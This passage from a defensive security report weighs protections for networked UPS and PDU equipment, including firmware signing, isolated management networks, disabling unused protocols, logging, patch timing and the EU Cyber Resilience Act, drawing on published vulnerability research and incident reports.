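In TLStorm, a signature check would have stopped Armis's altered firmware and so prevented the overheating. It would not have fixed the two flaws in the cloud connection. One of them, a buffer overflow, corrupts a genuine program while it is running, after any signature check has passed. The overflow in Vertiv's cards does the same. Secure boot would still make it harder for an intruder to stay on the device, because code that exists only in working memory disappears at the next restart.

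Firmware signing does not stop an attacker who uses the product's real functions. Claroty got into its Vertiv card by uploading a configuration file, which is not firmware. In the PowerPanel Business intrusion, the attacker used a feature of the genuine UPS software that runs scripts.

Armis called improper signing a recurring flaw in embedded devices and said it had found a similar one in Swisslog's pneumatic tube systems, which hospitals use. It also cited Cyclops Blink, malware that abused a firmware upgrade mechanism, so attackers had used this general method on other equipment before anyone showed that it worked on a UPS.

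Most of the burden of firmware signing falls on the maker, which has to keep its private key secret for as long as the products are in use. Signing also limits owners, because once the maker ends support, nobody else can write a fix that the device will accept.

### An isolated network with one way in

A management network carries only the traffic needed to monitor and control equipment such as UPSs and PDUs. It can have its own cables and switches or, more cheaply, run as a VLAN on shared ones. A firewall blocks other traffic, and administrators connect through a VPN or a server that they log in to first. Claroty also recommends restricting which devices inside the network can contact each other, so that an intruder on one PDU can't reach all the rest. It describes flat networks, which have no such divisions, as prevalent in data centres.

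Isolating the management network protects equipment against undiscovered flaws as well as the known ones in Vertiv and ABB products, because an attacker who can't reach a management card's login page can't bypass it.

The isolated network also has to block outgoing connections, which the cloud attacks on the Smart-UPS and iBoot-PDU relied on. The owner has to allow only one exception, the service that lets the UPS warn servers so they can shut down in an orderly way.

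PowerPanel Business is harder to isolate when it runs on a domain controller, which every Windows computer on the network has to reach. The owner could allow only the gateway to open PowerPanel's web console, but running the software on a less important server would be simpler.

Isolating a management network makes its gateway very valuable to an attacker. In its advisory on the Vertiv cards, CISA recommends VPNs for remote access but warns that they may have vulnerabilities and are only as secure as the devices connected to them. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck several renewable energy sites in Poland. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), each site had a combined VPN and firewall that provided remote access and divided the network. The attackers got in through that device, which was exposed to the internet.

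On the same day, an attack shut down a steam turbine at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) found that the attackers had compromised the central firewall, which managed the segment meant to keep equipment separate. The Polish cases did not involve UPS management, but a UPS network behind the same kind of gateway would have the same weakness. Owners have to update the gateway promptly and require multifactor authentication on it. A second firewall that the gateway's administrators can't reconfigure would also help.

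If the gateway gets its power from a UPS that an attacker has switched off, administrators can't log in to switch the UPS back on.

### Turning off the cloud and unused protocols

Each service that a device offers may contain flaws, and turning off a service keeps attackers from reaching them. For example, disconnecting a Smart-UPS or an iBoot-PDU from the cloud would have protected it from the cloud attacks.

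Claroty reported that Dataprobe's advice for the flaws found in 2022 was to disable SNMP, Telnet and HTTP if the owner did not use them. Turning off unencrypted HTTP but keeping encrypted HTTPS would probably have left the forgotten update page available, because the fault was in the page itself.

Restricting network access has the clearest benefit for Phoenix Contact's industrial UPS, whose Modbus "off" command is unprotected. Owners who don't use Modbus can disable or block it without losing anything. Those whose control system reads the battery level over Modbus must either get the reading another way or allow only that system to connect.

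This defence does little against the Vertiv bypass because the flaw was in the web interface, which Claroty says owners usually leave on to configure the card and the UPS.

Leaving the cloud can also make it harder to recover a remote site. The owner needs a VPN to reach the equipment, and if the VPN router freezes, the owner can't reach the PDU that could restart the router. A PDU that can restart the router automatically, such as the iBoot-PDU, avoids this problem.

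### Removing remote switching

If an owner only needs measurements, a metered PDU without relays is the safest choice, because an intruder has nothing to switch.

A setting that disables switching is weaker, because anyone who gains administrator rights can probably turn switching back on. Read-only accounts protect against a stolen monitoring password, but not against the Vertiv bypass, which gave access to protected functions without an account.

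Switching is harder to remove from a UPS because an orderly shutdown includes turning off the output to save the battery. An owner who doesn't need that feature can look for a model with a physical control that disables it. Leaving out the network card also removes the remote switching command, but the owner loses remote alarms too.

If the Ukrainian companies' UPSs had not accepted remote shutdown commands, the attackers could not have used them to turn off the servers and the telephone exchange, even with the right passwords. Disabling remote shutdown does not stop altered firmware, however, because firmware controls the inverter directly.

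The cost is that someone has to visit a machine that has stopped responding. For an unstaffed telecommunications site, that could mean hours of driving, and the owner would reasonably keep the relays. A data centre has less need of them. It usually has staff nearby, and most servers contain their own management controller that can restart them. (That controller needs protecting too.)

### Logging changes and commands

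Logging alone does not prevent attacks, but some of these attacks left time to react. In Ukraine, an alert about the newly scheduled data-centre shutdown could have warned staff before the blackout began and given them several hours to cancel the shutdown.

The most useful log entries record changes to passwords and settings, firmware updates, and immediate or delayed commands to switch an output. The device should send these entries to another machine at once, because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete the local copy, as Cyble's researchers found they could.

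A log may still miss an attack that bypasses the login. Claroty does not report what its Vertiv card recorded when the researchers replaced the password. Altered firmware could also stop sending log entries or send false ones. Monitoring the network separately helps with both problems. Claroty recommends software that learns how equipment normally communicates over Modbus, BACnet and SNMP and raises an alarm when that changes. Claroty sells such software, but the advice is sound for equipment that can't run its own security software.

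Monitoring power equipment mainly takes staff attention. The equipment rarely does anything unusual, so alerts about output commands should be rare enough for someone to read every one. That person also needs to know what maintenance is planned.

### Who installs the updates

Nearly a quarter of the UPSs in Claroty's 2026 study ran outdated firmware, as did 40% of the building management systems and 59% of the power-monitoring devices in the same data centres. Claroty gives no figure for PDUs and doesn't say how far behind a device had to be to count as outdated.

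Claroty attributes the backlog to the planned downtime and operational risk involved in updating a UPS. That explanation holds for many updates to the firmware that runs the power electronics, but it is weaker for a network card, which should be able to restart without affecting the servers. During the update the owner loses remote monitoring and possibly the shutdown warning, so it is better to update when no storm is forecast.

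PDUs are less predictable because the computer that restarts during an update may also control the relays, as it does in the iBoot-PDU. An owner should find out what the outlets do during the restart before updating a unit that feeds something important. Where servers have two feeds, staff can update the PDU on one feed and check it before updating the other.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how long UPS cards and PDUs stay in service, but indirect evidence suggests many years. The oldest iBoot-PDUs could now be ten years old. Armis's researchers described UPSs as "often installed and forgotten", according to Help Net Security. A forgotten device can easily remain in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it.

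Some models, such as Eaton's PADM devices and the discontinued Smart-UPSs, will never get a fix. If the flaw is in a removable network card, the owner may need to replace only the card, or can remove it and keep using the UPS. A PDU with a built-in computer is harder to replace because everything in the rack has to be unplugged, but the owner can disconnect its network cable at no cost and without cutting the power. Owners who can't accept replacement or disconnection have to rely on network isolation for as long as the device stays in use.

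### How long owners had before the details came out

Attackers can learn from an advisory that a flaw exists, and they may learn how to exploit it from a researcher's full account. The owner's best chance to update is after the fix is released and before that account is published.

| Flaws | Fix available | Technical account | Time to update first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLStorm, first models to get a fix | By March 2022 | 8 March 2022 | Little or none |
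| TLStorm, later models | May to November 2022 | 8 March 2022 | None |
| iBoot-PDU, Claroty's first seven flaws | June 2022 | September 2022 | About three months |
| iBoot-PDU, Trellix's five flaws | 4 August 2023 | 12 August 2023 | Eight days |
| Vertiv cards | By 20 May 2025 | About 9 June 2026 | At least a year |
| ABB card | By 7 January 2026 | None from outside researchers | – |
| Eaton PADM devices | Never | Withheld so far | – |

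The iBoot-PDU fix dates are estimates based on its version numbers.

Owners of Vertiv devices had by far the longest time to patch before disclosure, although there are no figures on how many did. The delay gave only limited secrecy, because Vertiv offers its firmware online and a skilled attacker could have compared the old and new versions to see what had changed.

Attackers sometimes move quickly once details of a flaw are public. *Hackers Probe Newly Disclosed Flaws in Copeland Refrigeration Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck disclosed 14 flaws in the controllers in November 2026 and that attackers soon targeted two of them. The controllers are building equipment from a different industry, but their owners also tend to update slowly. There is no sign yet that attackers have targeted the Vertiv cards. The summary of *Flaws in UPS & HVAC systems could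 collapse an entire data center operation* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes hackers "breaking into cooling and backup power systems", but Claroty had reported research on a card it had bought.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers' handling of such flaws used to be largely voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is replacing this voluntary approach with legal duties in two stages. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

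The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network. This includes UPS network cards and networked PDUs, but not basic PDUs with no electronics. The Act also counts a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs the service for one of its functions, so it probably covers services like Dataprobe's.

Makers currently have to report only severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, using a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a main notification within 72. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Makers do not have to report a flaw that researchers have only demonstrated. On the public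 evidence, none of the flaws in the Vertiv, ABB and Dataprobe products would have required a report.

The software company Wirtek points out that the reporting duty also applies to products already on the market, so it covers cards installed years ago. If a maker learned that an attacker had exploited a flaw in one of these cards, it would have to tell the authorities within a day. The reports are not automatically public, but the Act also requires makers to inform affected users.

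From December 2027, new products must be secure by default and protect their programs and settings from unauthorised changes. The Act does not prescribe firmware signatures, but an update system like the one Armis found in the Smart-UPS would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Makers will have to show that they comply before they apply the CE mark. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products may need an independent assessment first. The Act's lists of such products do not name UPSs or PDUs, so makers can probably assess most of these devices themselves.

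Makers must also fix vulnerabilities during a support period, which is normally at least five years. An owner may keep a PDU long after that period ends, although NCSC Ireland describes the maker's responsibility as lasting for a product's "full operational lifecycle". The duty to fix vulnerabilities generally does not cover products that reached the market before 11 December 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies them later. Eaton would therefore have no duty under the Act to fix the PADM devices it has already sold, though it would apparently have to report an attack on them.
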